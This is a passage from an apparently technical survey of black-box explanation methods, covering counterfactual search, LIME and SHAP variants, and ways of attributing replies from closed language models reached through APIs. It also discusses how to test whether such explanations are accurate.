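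where the weight w changes during the search. An earlier method minimised Q with the predictor's gradients. DISCOVER replaces them with trial and selection:

1. Calculate how much each person contributes to Q, and select the k people who contribute most.
2. Create M versions of the group in which only these people change.
3. Query the changed records and keep the version with the lowest Q, or the current group if no version improves on it.
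4. After a set number of rounds, test statistically whether both distances are within the chosen limits. If they aren't, return nothing.

Since the other scores are already known, each round takes M × k queries, or 60 for 20 versions that each change three people. When proposing changes, DISCOVER favours directions that reduce the distance to the original inputs, a distance it can calculate without the model. This keeps the changes small, but better outcomes have to come from selection. In an ablation test, removing this guidance raised the input distance on all five datasets, for example from 0.053 to 0.091 on cardiovascular data, while the output distance changed much less.

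For tree-based models predicting reoffending (the COMPAS data), DISCOVER had an output distance of 0.141 and DiCE, which treats each person separately, had one of 0.238. Their input distances were similar. Gu and colleagues state that DISCOVER had the lowest output distance in every test on models without gradients, but in their home loan results, GLOBE, which moves many people in the same direction, had a lower one (0.114 against 0.160). GLOBE's input distance was much larger, at 6.66 against 0.05. Where gradients were available, neither DISCOVER nor the gradient-based method was consistently better.

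A group explanation may not explain an individual's outcome. DISCOVER can reach its target by changing only some members of the group, so a refused applicant may find that their own record is unchanged.

### When the nearest counterfactual is hard to find

The difficulty of finding the nearest counterfactual depends on the type of model. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results, most of which assume yes-or-no features. A polynomial-time algorithm has a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem has no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

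| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, single decision tree, monotonic model | Polynomial time |
| Network of rectified linear units | NP-complete |
| k-nearest neighbours with yes-or-no features | NP-complete |
| Sum or average of many trees | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |

They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best, where p is any polynomial in the model's size n. This holds for networks with one hidden layer, averaged trees and nearest-neighbour models.

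The result can be this extreme because the hard part is finding any valid counterfactual. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions. A model can encode a 3-SAT problem by giving the desired prediction only when all the conditions hold, so a search that always found a valid counterfactual would solve every such problem. If λ is tiny, the objective is far larger for any wrong prediction than for a right one, so even a very loose approximation has to be valid.

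Finding a valid counterfactual is usually easier in lending, because any past applicant who got the loan provides one. The nearest counterfactual may still be hard to find. The results also describe the worst case, and the question is largely open for continuous features.

The favourable results for simple models require access to the model's internals. Suppose a decision tree approves only one combination of 20 yes-or-no features. Anyone who can read the tree can find that combination immediately, but finding it from labels alone may take about a million queries.

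When features are yes-or-no, a search can prove that a counterfactual changes as few features as possible by testing every smaller set of changes. With 20 features, testing every change of up to three takes 1,350 queries. With 60 features and up to five changes, it takes about six million. Growing Spheres, MOC and ACE test far fewer combinations, so they can't give such a proof. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a useful counterfactual instead of the best one, unless the application requires the best.

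### Why two searches can give the same person different answers

The earlier applicant with £2,000 of excess debt needed £1,500 more in savings, £1,500 less debt, or a combination. A search that minimises straight-line distance changes both by £750, because that distance is about £1,061 instead of £1,500. A search that penalises each changed feature tends to change only one.

Whether a search recommends saving £1,500 or paying off £1,500 of debt depends on how it scales the two features. Suppose savings in the data range over £100,000 and debts over £20,000. MOC's distance divides each change by the feature's range, so £1,500 is 1.5% for savings and 7.5% for debt, which makes saving the smaller change. But if most people save little, the standard deviation might be £3,000 for savings and £5,000 for debt. The same £1,500 is then 0.5 standard deviations for savings and 0.3 for debt, so a search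 that scales by standard deviation would recommend paying off debt.

The result also depends on the random seed. Guerrero and Rojas ran ACE 100 times on the same diabetes record with different seeds. All 100 counterfactuals were valid, but their distances from the record varied, with a mean of 34.1 and a standard deviation of 14.3 in the data's original units.

Some methods therefore return several counterfactuals. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review, distinguishes between sets whose members make different trade-offs among the criteria and sets whose members lie far apart in the feature space. A set of the first kind might include a small but unusual change to one feature and a larger but more typical change to the same feature. A set of the second kind might show a loan applicant that either saving more or reducing debt would work. If the lender discloses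 only one counterfactual, it decides which option the applicant learns about.

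## Explaining language models reached through an API

A language model replies with text, so an explainer has no class score to track. Masking and counterfactual search can still explain why a model gave a particular reply to a particular prompt, the question *CELL your Model* (2024) addresses. With text-only access, both methods need a way to turn replies into numbers.

### What changes when the output is text

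Suppose a customer gives an assistant a 200-sentence home insurance policy and asks whether it covers a burst pipe. The assistant replies, "Yes, up to £5,000." An attribution should show which sentences of the policy led to this reply.

If the explainer deletes a sentence and queries the model again, the reply might be "The policy covers this damage to a limit of £5,000", which means the same as the original reply but uses almost entirely different words. A reply of "No, up to £5,000 applies only to storms" would share several words with the original but mean the opposite. The explainer therefore needs a scoring function to compare each new reply with the original, and the explanation depends on that function as much as on the baseline.

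The input is also discrete. An explainer can raise an applicant's income by £1, but it can't make a similarly small change to the word "covers". It has to delete words, swap them for similar ones, or have another language model fill the gap. Deleting words can leave a prompt unlike anything a customer would write, while filling the gap adds content that may itself change the reply.

The same prompt can produce different replies because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Some APIs let the user reduce this randomness, but the explanation then covers only the reply the model is most likely to give.

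In an early demonstration from 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied their likelihood-ratio saliency maps to GPT-Vision, an OpenAI model that accepted images and returned only text. Their hand-picked examples show that the method can produce a sensible map, but not how often it does.

### Turning replies into a score

The closest equivalent of a class score is the probability of the original reply y = (y₁, …, y_T) given the prompt x:

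$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If the first token, "Yes", has a probability of 0.9 with the full policy and 0.2 without sentence 57, and the other tokens are unaffected, deleting that sentence lowers the reply's log-probability by ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.5. One query measures this, without repeated sampling, but the API must return the probability of a reply that the explainer supplies. Most endpoints return no probabilities, and the rest list only the most likely tokens at each position. Such a list is often enough for a first word such as "Yes", but not for the later words of a long reply once the new reply diverges from it.

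Another option is to measure the similarity between replies. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts shared words and phrases, so it penalises paraphrases. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which recommend the same treatment. They instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but two replies that differ only by the word "not" can have similar embeddings.

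A third approach uses a separate model as a judge. A preference model estimates which of two replies people would prefer, and a natural language inference (NLI) model estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. An NLI model should distinguish "covered" from "not covered". But the explanation then depends on two models, and an error by the judge looks the same as an effect of the prompt.

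The explainer can also keep the closed model's reply fixed and compute its likelihood under a smaller open model, whose probabilities are all available. This removes the sampling noise and nearly all the API costs, but the scores then come from a different model.

### The cost of one removal per sentence

Deleting each of the policy's 200 sentences in turn and sampling five replies per prompt takes 1,000 calls, plus five for the full policy. This doesn't test interactions between sentences, so, like any occlusion test, it would miss a £5,000 limit that two sentences both state. Testing every pair would take another 99,500 calls.

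Five samples are also too few for reliable results. Suppose the assistant answers "yes" 90% of the time with the full policy, and that deleting an irrelevant sentence leaves this rate unchanged. The chance of getting at most three "yes" replies out of five is about 8%, so around 16 irrelevant sentences would appear to lower the rate from 90% to 60% or less. Drawing 50 new replies for each sentence that appears to matter would take about 800 more calls and reduce the standard error from 0.13 to 0.04.

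Random masks use the calls more efficiently because every reply provides information about every sentence. If each of 1,000 prompts keeps a random half of the policy, the estimated average effect of one sentence on the rate of "yes" replies has a standard error of at most about 0.03. The same prompt doesn't need to be sampled twice, since averaging over masks also reduces the noise in the replies. But the estimate measures a sentence's effect when half the policy is missing, which may differ from its effect in the full document. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, extends LIME and SHAP to tasks such as summarising a document or answering questions about it.

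### Comparing distributions of replies

Because two single replies can differ by chance, Rauba and colleagues compare whole sets of replies. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), works as follows:

1. Sample n replies to the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with one of its k nearest neighbours, the tokens with the most similar embeddings.
3. Sample m replies to the altered prompt.
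4. Embed all the replies and compute the energy distance between the two sets, together with a p-value for the hypothesis that the swap had no effect.
5. Average the results over the k neighbours and over every place where the token occurs.

The energy distance is twice the average distance between replies from different sets, minus the average distance within each set:

$$D=2\,\overline{d(y,y')}-\overline{d(y_i,y_j)}-\overline{d(y'_i,y'_j)}$$

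DBSA needs only the model's replies, so its scores describe the closed model itself. However, it is expensive, taking 3,010 calls for 100 tokens with three neighbours each and ten replies per prompt.

The formula as printed uses similarities in place of distances, which reverses its sign. The choice of similarity also matters more than the paper suggests. If d is one minus the cosine similarity of embeddings of length 1, the formula simplifies to

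$$D=\|\mu-\mu'\|^2$$

where μ and μ′ are the average embeddings of the two sets. A swap that made the replies more varied without moving their average would then score zero, although Rauba and colleagues chose the energy distance partly to capture more than a shift in the average. The ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings would detect such a change.

With few samples, even an irrelevant token gets a positive score. If two replies to the same prompt have an average cosine similarity of 0.8 and the swap has no effect, the expected D is 0.08 with five replies per set and 0.02 with 20. The p-values are meant to separate this noise from real effects, but the average of several p-values is not generally a valid p-value unless it is doubled. A user who tests 100 irrelevant tokens at the 5% level should also expect about five false alarms.

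In the paper's legal advice example, the replies to one prompt depended mainly on the alleged crime, while the replies to another were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. The method works well for names because the prompt still reads naturally when one name replaces another. For other words, the nearest neighbour may be a synonym, which tests only the choice of wording, or an opposite, which changes the question. The paper relies on illustrations and tests of DBSA's settings, and doesn't compare DBSA with other methods on a benchmark.

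### CELL edits the prompt until the reply changes

CELL (contrastive explanations for large language models), from IBM Research, searches for a counterfactual, which is a small edit to the prompt that makes the model's reply contradict the original reply or become less preferable. The user chooses the score and the threshold for success. For summaries, the score combines a BLEU comparison of the original and edited prompts with a BLEU comparison of their replies.

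The exhaustive search has four steps:

1. Split the prompt into n pieces of K consecutive words.
2. Mask each piece in turn, let an infilling model write a replacement, and send each of the n edited prompts to the language model.
3. Score the replies. Stop if one passes the threshold.
4. Otherwise, keep the edit with the highest score and repeat the search on the remaining pieces.

Searching a prompt of 20 pieces takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 calls, not counting the original reply. Trying every combination of pieces would take more than a million, so the search is exhaustive only within each round. It can miss two edits that work together if neither looks promising alone.

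The budgeted search divides its calls between new edits to the original prompt and further edits to prompts it has already changed. It samples a few edits of each prompt, keeps the better half of the results, and samples more edits of those. It repeats this until an edit passes the threshold or the budget runs out. The first version of the paper calls the exhaustive search CELL and the budgeted one CELL-budget, while the current version calls them m-CELL and CELL.

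The paper counted the model calls made by both searches on 500 short prompts about moral questions, and the table shows the averages. The models were two Llama 2 chat models from 2023, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the score was preference.

| Words per piece | 13B, exhaustive | 13B, budgeted | 70B, exhaustive | 70B, budgeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3 | 13.5 | 27.6 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
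| 3 | 9.2 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

The budgeted search saved calls only when each word was a separate piece. With three-word pieces, there are so few options that trying them all takes fewer calls. *CELL your Model* concludes that the exhaustive search is then also faster. That was true for the larger model, but on the smaller one the exhaustive search took 72 seconds per explanation, while the budgeted search took 66 despite making more calls.

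The searches found a successful edit for 88% to 97% of prompts. On average, they changed 12% to 16% of the words when the pieces were single words and 23% to 28% when the pieces were three words long, so larger pieces gave less precise explanations. The budgeted search needed more calls for longer news articles.

As a further check, each model was asked directly for a less preferable reply, and the replies that CELL found scored even lower. This shows that the search reduces the preference score. However, the score measures how well the new reply answers the original prompt, so an edit can succeed just by changing the question. If CELL replaces "pipe" with "window", the assistant will talk about windows, and its reply will be a poor answer to the question about the pipe, but the customer will learn nothing from the edit.

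A test of CELL on a chatbot trained on a company's conduct guidelines, with a budget of 100 queries, produced both kinds of result. The chatbot said that an employee may not consult for a competitor, even with approval. After CELL changed "is a competitor" to "is not part", along with some wording about who must approve, the chatbot said yes. The edit changed a condition that probably decided the answer. In another example, CELL turned a question about importing products into one about compliance in general, and the chatbot named a different office because it was answering a different question.

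An edit may also appear to succeed by chance. Suppose the model contradicts its usual answer in 5% of replies to the unchanged prompt, and no edit changes that rate. After 13 calls, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The search stops at the first contradiction, so it would report the edit used in that call as the explanation. Sampling several fresh replies to both the original and the edited prompt would expose most such cases and take far fewer calls than the search.

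All the replies come from the model under study, so a confirmed edit changes that model's reply. It may not be the smallest edit that does so, and a different infilling model could lead to a different edit.

### Computing the explanation on an open substitute

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, reduce the number of calls to the closed model to one. The closed model writes the reply, and a smaller open model does the rest:

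1. Mask some of the words or sentences in the prompt, and repeat this for N different masks.
2. For each masked prompt, compute how likely the open model considers every token of the fixed reply.
3. Measure how far these predictions differ from those with the full prompt.
4. Fit a linear model to the differences, as LIME does, giving more weight to masked prompts that stay close to the original.

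The closeness in step 4 comes from the open model's embeddings of the prompt. These use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode relative positions, so removing a sentence disturbs the comparison less than it would with absolute positions. The method reports only the absolute value of each coefficient, so the result does not show whether a sentence made the reply more or less likely.

Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, which queries the closed model for every altered prompt and compares the generated texts. They used 50 quiz questions and marked the five most influential words in each by hand. Each method got 60 altered prompts per question. gSMILE ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and RoPE-LIME on an open Qwen model with eight billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. gSMILE scored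 0.43, worse than chance, and RoPE-LIME scored 0.56, only slightly better than chance.

A second test used questions that come with several documents, where annotators had marked the sentences that support the answer. RoPE-LIME beat removing one sentence at a time in every group of questions, for example with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.50 for prompts of 9 to 11 sentences. It chose its masks with a scheme called Sparse-K, which uses N = c log K masked prompts. Here c depends on the number of sentences M, and equals M in the best settings for four or more sentences. N then grows as M log M, not logarithmically in M as the paper describes, and so faster than the number of prompts for single removals. With natural logarithms, 11 sentences need about 21 masked prompts instead of 11. Picov and Goru also picked the best of 18 settings for each group on the same questions they used to report the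 results. In the smallest group, of 24 questions, the best setting scored 0.82 and the third best 0.63.

Neither test shows that the explanations describe GPT-4o mini. The reference answers are human judgments about which words or sentences should matter, and the model may have relied on different ones. Picov and Goru could have tested this by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and querying GPT-4o mini again.

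An explanation computed on an open substitute describes the closed model only as far as the two agree, and they have to agree on the masked prompts as well as the original. Suppose the insurance policy states the £5,000 limit in sentences 57 and 140. If one model reads only the first and the other only the second, both give the same reply to the full policy, but the correct attributions have nothing in common. Agreement on masked prompts does give a guarantee. Let v and w be the scores of the closed and the open model, and suppose they differ by at most ε for every mask S. Then for each sentence i,

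$$\Big|\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]-\big[w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\big]\Big|\le 2\varepsilon$$

Occlusion scores and Shapley values are differences or averages of differences of this form, so they too can differ by at most 2ε.

Checking every mask is impossible, but a sample can reveal poor agreement between the two models. If they give equivalent replies to 30 randomly masked prompts, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 10% of such prompts. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also apply a statistical screening step before relying on explanations from a cheaper model. According to a summary of the paper, these explanations kept over 90% fidelity, cost 88.2% less, and were accurate enough to help shorten prompts and remove poisoned examples. Screening matters because high average fidelity does not guarantee that the models agree on any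 particular prompt.

### Training an explainer in advance

A user who needs explanations for many prompts can also save calls by training a network to produce the explanations directly. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train such a network, ESCI, in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. Given a prompt, a reply and one chosen sentence of the reply, ESCI scores each sentence of the prompt.

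The method first collects replies from the closed model and trains an energy model on them. This network gives a prompt and a reply a low number E if they fit together and a high number if they don't. During training it has to tell real pairs from false ones, by minimising

$$-\log\frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}+\sum_{(x',y')}e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the false pairs and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Some false pairs combine the prompt with a reply written by a person or another model, which teaches the network the target model's style. Others combine parts of prompts and replies that don't belong together, which teaches it which sentences are related. The second kind made up 90% of the loss in the final version.

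The explainer then learns to pick a set of prompt sentences x_S for a target sentence y_T by minimising

$$E(x_S,\,y_T)-E(x\setminus x_S,\,y_T)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here x∖x_S is the rest of the prompt, and m lists how strongly the explainer selects each sentence. The selected sentences should fit the target and the rest should not. The last term keeps the selection small.

Training ESCI took 20,000 queries to the target model, after which its explanations need none. LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt in the same paper, so Rezaee and colleagues calculate that ESCI uses fewer queries overall after 20 prompts. But 1,000 queries is a lot for prompts of about 15 sentences. Removing each sentence in turn and collecting five replies to each version, including the full prompt, takes 80 queries. Compared with that method, ESCI uses fewer queries overall only after 250 prompts.

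The researchers tested the explanations by prompting the model again, first with only the selected sentences and then with only the others. The faithfulness gap is the share of the target sentence's content that reappears in the first output minus the share that reappears in the second. They measured this share with three scores. The table shows the gap for biographies written from lists of facts by two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both treated as black boxes.

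| Method | Entailment (Llama, Gemma) | Embedding similarity (Llama, Gemma) | Likelihood (Llama, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with text only | 0.131, 0.250 | 0.301, 0.298 | 0.421, 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.108, 0.228 | 0.023, 0.023 | 0.124, 0.204 |
| Matching words in prompt and reply | 0.060, 0.180 | 0.240, 0.247 | 0.725, 0.725 |
| Model's own explanation | 0.066, 0.289 | −0.099, −0.065 | −0.147, 0.014 |
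| Random sentences | −0.244, −0.283 | −0.107, −0.152 | −0.180, −0.130 |

LIME had a larger gap than ESCI in all six comparisons. Simple word matching beat ESCI on embedding similarity and likelihood but lost to it on entailment, so which method looks better depends on the scoring function. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the main measure. On entailment, ESCI had a larger gap than Llama's own explanations but a smaller one than Gemma's (0.228 against 0.289), so their statement that ESCI exceeded the models' own explanations is true only for Llama.

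The gap also depends on how many sentences a method selects. Random selection scores below zero partly because it picks few sentences and leaves most of the information in the rest. A method that selects more sentences has an advantage even if its choices are no better, and ESCI's training favours small selections.

ESCI learns mainly which sentences tend to go together in the target model's prompts and replies. Another competent model would often produce similar pairs, so much of what ESCI learns may not be specific to the target. An optional training step tests what the target relies on by querying it with masked prompts. Without this step, the evidence is observational, as Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge. In one example, GPT-4o mini explained why people say "half a dozen" by describing a box of cookies. For one sentence of this reply, ESCI gave a score of 0.82 to the instruction "Explain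 like I'm five" and 0.18 to the question itself. When asked to score the same sentences, GPT-4o mini gave 0 to the instruction and 0.70 to the question. Sampling a few replies to the prompt without the instruction would provide better evidence than either set of scores.

Hwang, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, also train an explainer in advance, but they learn from the effects of selecting words. Their network, called a policy, assigns a probability π_θ(S) to each subset S of the input's words, where θ stands for the network's weights. The reward R(S) measures how informative the subset is about the black box's prediction. Training uses REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient of the average reward from

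$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[R(S)\big]=\mathbb E\big[R(S)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(S)\big]$$

This is the likelihood-ratio estimator with random word choices in place of random noise. Only the policy has to be differentiable, so the method works with a closed language model and discrete words. The policy also uses a graph of the linguistic relations between words to favour subsets that make sense together over scattered ones.

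Once trained, the policy selects words in a single pass, without a search for each input. Hwang and colleagues report that it outperformed both conventional black-box methods and gradient-based methods. The graph makes the selections easier to read, but it also makes the policy prefer linguistically coherent subsets, which may not match what the model relies on. For example, if a stray punctuation mark affects a classifier's prediction, the policy is less likely to select it. A user can check a selection by prompting the model with only the selected words and then with only the other words, repeating each prompt if the replies vary.

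## Testing whether a query-based explanation is accurate

A query-based explanation can be wrong because it uses too few random queries, or because its queries look nothing like the inputs the model receives in use. The test that researchers use to judge an explanation can also rank one method above another for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Each problem needs its own check, since fixing one may not fix the others. More queries reduce sampling noise, for example, but don't make a masked photograph more realistic.

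### Noise from random queries

Suppose a model returns 0.9 for an input, and an explainer uses the one-point gradient estimate with a smoothing radius of 0.1. Each sample adds noise of about 0.9/0.1 = 9 to every entry of the gradient. Averaging 5,000 queries reduces the standard error to 9/√5,000 ≈ 0.13. If the true gradient for a feature is 0.01, the estimate still has a 47% chance of having the wrong sign. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 3.2 million queries. For a nearly linear model with 784 features whose gradients are all about 0.01, subtracting f(x) from each score reduces the standard error to about 0.004 with the same 5,000 queries.

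When an explanation is an average over independent queries, computing its standard error takes no extra queries. The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual terms divided by the square root of their number, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. In the example, that is about ±0.25. A mirrored pair counts as one term because its two queries are not independent. In a map of 150,528 pixel values, about 7,500 of these intervals would exclude zero by chance even if the model ignored the image.

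KernelSHAP fits a regression, so its users often estimate the spread of its estimates with a bootstrap, which resamples the queries already collected and refits the model each time. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) compares bootstrap estimates with 300 full reruns on life expectancy data. With 16 features and 402 subsets, the bootstrap built into the shapr software package underestimated the standard deviation for most features. Aanes proposes a version for subsets drawn without repeats. It includes each subset zero, one or two times, and the chance of zero or two falls to zero as the sample approaches all possible subsets, when the Shapley values are exact. This version closely matched the reruns with 16 features but sometimes underestimated the spread with five.

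Rerunning the explainer with new random seeds is the most direct check. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) summarises R runs by their average agreement over all pairs:

$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\big(\phi^{(a)},\phi^{(b)}\big)$$

where φ^(a) is the attribution from run a and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs put the features in the same order. This measure ignores the sizes of the attributions, so it should accompany their spread and not replace it.

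Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much KernelSHAP and LIME explanations changed between reruns for a random forest that predicted the incomes of 120 people. The median rank correlation between reruns was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.09 percentage points with KernelSHAP and 0.44 with LIME. However, the comparison was unequal because LIME used 5,000 queries, while KernelSHAP used 1,500 feature subsets, each averaged over 40 rows of data. With 12 features, there are 4,094 subsets besides the empty and full ones, so 1,500 samples can cover more than a third of them.

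The spread between seeds also shows whether two explanations differ by more than sampling noise. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using six ways of forming the bands. KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its own noise in all six cases, but LIME's did so in only two. The banded and original runs shared their random draws, so the smaller LIME changes may still be real, but someone comparing two runs with separate draws couldn't tell them from noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.007 between KernelSHAP reruns and 0.145 between explanations of different models, so rerun noise is too small to account for the disagreement between models.

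### Versions of LIME that vary less

Early tests found that LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's image maps often changed with the random seed. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) used LIME to explain one prediction about a breast tumour 100 times, with 1,000 queries per run. LIME picked five of the 30 features each time, but only three features appeared in every run.

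Their method, S-LIME, keeps adding queries until the choice of features is likely to survive a rerun. LIME's Lasso step adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the average products of each query's unexplained remainder with the leading feature and the runner-up. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

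where s² is the variance of the difference for a single query, n is the number of queries and z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 allows for the sampling error of the rerun as well as that of the current run. If the lead is only one standard error, S-LIME multiplies the number of queries by 1.645² ≈ 2.7 and starts again. Two equally important features would keep it going for ever, so the user sets a maximum.

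The table shows the agreement between 20 runs, measured by the Jaccard index. This is the number of features that two selections share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The sepsis model was a recurrent neural network that took 25 measurements at each of 24 time points as input, giving 600 features.

| Features compared | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
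|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

On the tumour data, LIME always found the same top two features, but not always in the same order. S-LIME could use up to 10,000 queries on the tumour data and 100,000 on the sepsis data, while LIME had 1,000. The results show that LIME needed more queries, but not that S-LIME would beat LIME if both used the same number.

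Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, reduce the variation with prior knowledge instead. They fit a Bayesian linear surrogate, whose coefficients combine a prior guess μ₀ with LIME's estimate β̂ from n queries. For a single feature and equally weighted queries, the result is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

λ is the confidence in the prior, α the precision of the observations and w the weight of each query. With λ/α = 200, w = 1 and 100 queries, two thirds of the coefficient comes from the prior. Since the prior is the same in every run, the coefficients vary less between runs. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME. Zhao and colleagues took priors from explanations of similar inputs, from a tool that looks for planted triggers and from Grad-CAM, which requires access to the model's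 internals. They acknowledge that a bad prior could make the explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

*CLIMAX* (Nanavati and Prasad, 2023) replaces LIME's linear regression with logistic regression and balances the queries between the classes. Over 20 runs on each of ten inputs from four datasets, its top five features agreed more closely from run to run than those of LIME, BayLIME or S-LIME. But S-LIME is designed to add queries until its explanation is stable, and Nanavati and Prasad allowed it only 1.5 times the original number.

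Consistency between runs doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, since fixing the random seed makes every run identical. One variant of LIME avoids random sampling by using only training data, but *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that this variant may approximate the model badly where there are few training points. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), linear surrogates give stable but oversimplified explanations, while more flexible surrogates fit the model better but vary more between runs.

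### Queries unlike real inputs

KernelSHAP builds a query by combining some of an applicant's values with values from other records. For an applicant aged 22, it might query the model about a 22-year-old with 30 years in their current job. The model returns a score, but no real applicant will receive it, and the training data gave the model no basis for scoring such a person. Masked photographs and very noisy images raise the same problem. A model's owner can also make it respond differently to artificial queries than to real inputs, in which case the explanation may not describe its normal behaviour.

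The values that replace the missing features also determine what question the attribution answers:

| Replacement | Question | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | What does this part add to an empty input? | Parts that are already black get no credit |
| Blur | What does the fine detail add? | Colours and rough shapes remain visible |
| Values sampled independently | What does this value add compared with other people's values? | Some combinations are impossible |
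| Values sampled to fit the known features | What does this value add to what the others already suggest? | Features the model ignores can get credit |

Suppose two features are always equal and average 0, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), sampling absent features independently gives Shapley values of 1 and 0. These values describe the model correctly, but computing them requires queries such as (1, −1) that never occur in the data. If the replacement values must instead be consistent with the known features, each feature determines the other. Either feature alone then gives an expected score of 1, and the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Realistic queries can therefore credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a Shapley value is not fully defined until its author states how absent features are treated.

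For images, a generative model can fill the masked parts with plausible content. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fixed colour rules, including black and several averages, for filling LIME's masked superpixels in a photograph that a network labelled "band-aid". None of the explanations ranked the plaster first. A fixed colour can fail because it resembles the original or because the outline of the patch still reveals the object. Their method, LILI, fills the masked parts with a network called LaMa, and its explanation ranked the plaster first.

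They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that an image network extracts from real and altered photographs. A lower distance means the altered photographs are more realistic. LIME-G, an earlier generative version of LIME, uses an older network to fill in the removed parts of an image.

| Method | Distance from real images | Agreement between ten runs | Seconds per explanation |
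|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, average colour | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | 0.723 | 9 |
| LILI | 6.7 | 0.852 | 12 |

Kendall's W measures the agreement between rankings, from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones. LILI needs no more queries than LIME, but filling in the missing superpixels nearly triples the running time and makes the explanations slightly less stable. Lindl and colleagues suggest that stability drops because the fill for one superpixel depends on which others are missing. The older generator was worse than a flat colour on both realism and stability.

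A good generator can also restore the object it is supposed to remove. In a picture of rose hips, LaMa painted the hips back in from a few pixels left at the edge of the mask. Enlarging the mask by eight pixels removed the hips, but larger masks overlap neighbouring superpixels. Lindl and colleagues found that three pixels worked best on average, but they tested this on the same 100 images they used to compare the methods, so LILI's lead in explanation quality may be somewhat overstated.

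### What a deletion score measures

A deletion test also needs replacement values, and the choice of values can change which method scores best. Suppose a model returns x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (0.9, 0.4). Replacing each feature with zero lowers the output by 0.9 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, so removing x₁ first gives the better score. If the replacement is a blurred copy with values (0.8, 0.1), the output falls by only 0.1 for x₁ and by 0.6 for x₂, so removing x₂ first is better. Occlusion with black therefore scores higher when the test replaces features with zero, and occlusion with blur scores higher when it uses the blurred copy, although both describe the same model correctly. GEEX's lead over the raw gradient estimate also shrank by more than half when the test used noise instead of the baseline values.

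The advantage of using the same perturbations for the explanation and the test is even clearer for infidelity, another common measure. It asks how well an attribution φ predicts the effect of subtracting a random perturbation I from the input:

$$\text{Infidelity}(\phi)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(I^\top\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Sarpong and Commey cite the result that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares solution

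$$\phi^*=\mathbb E\big[II^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]$$

Given enough queries, a method that fits a linear surrogate to the same perturbations as the test will score best because of how the test is built. A fairer comparison would use several kinds of perturbation, including at least one that none of the competing methods used.

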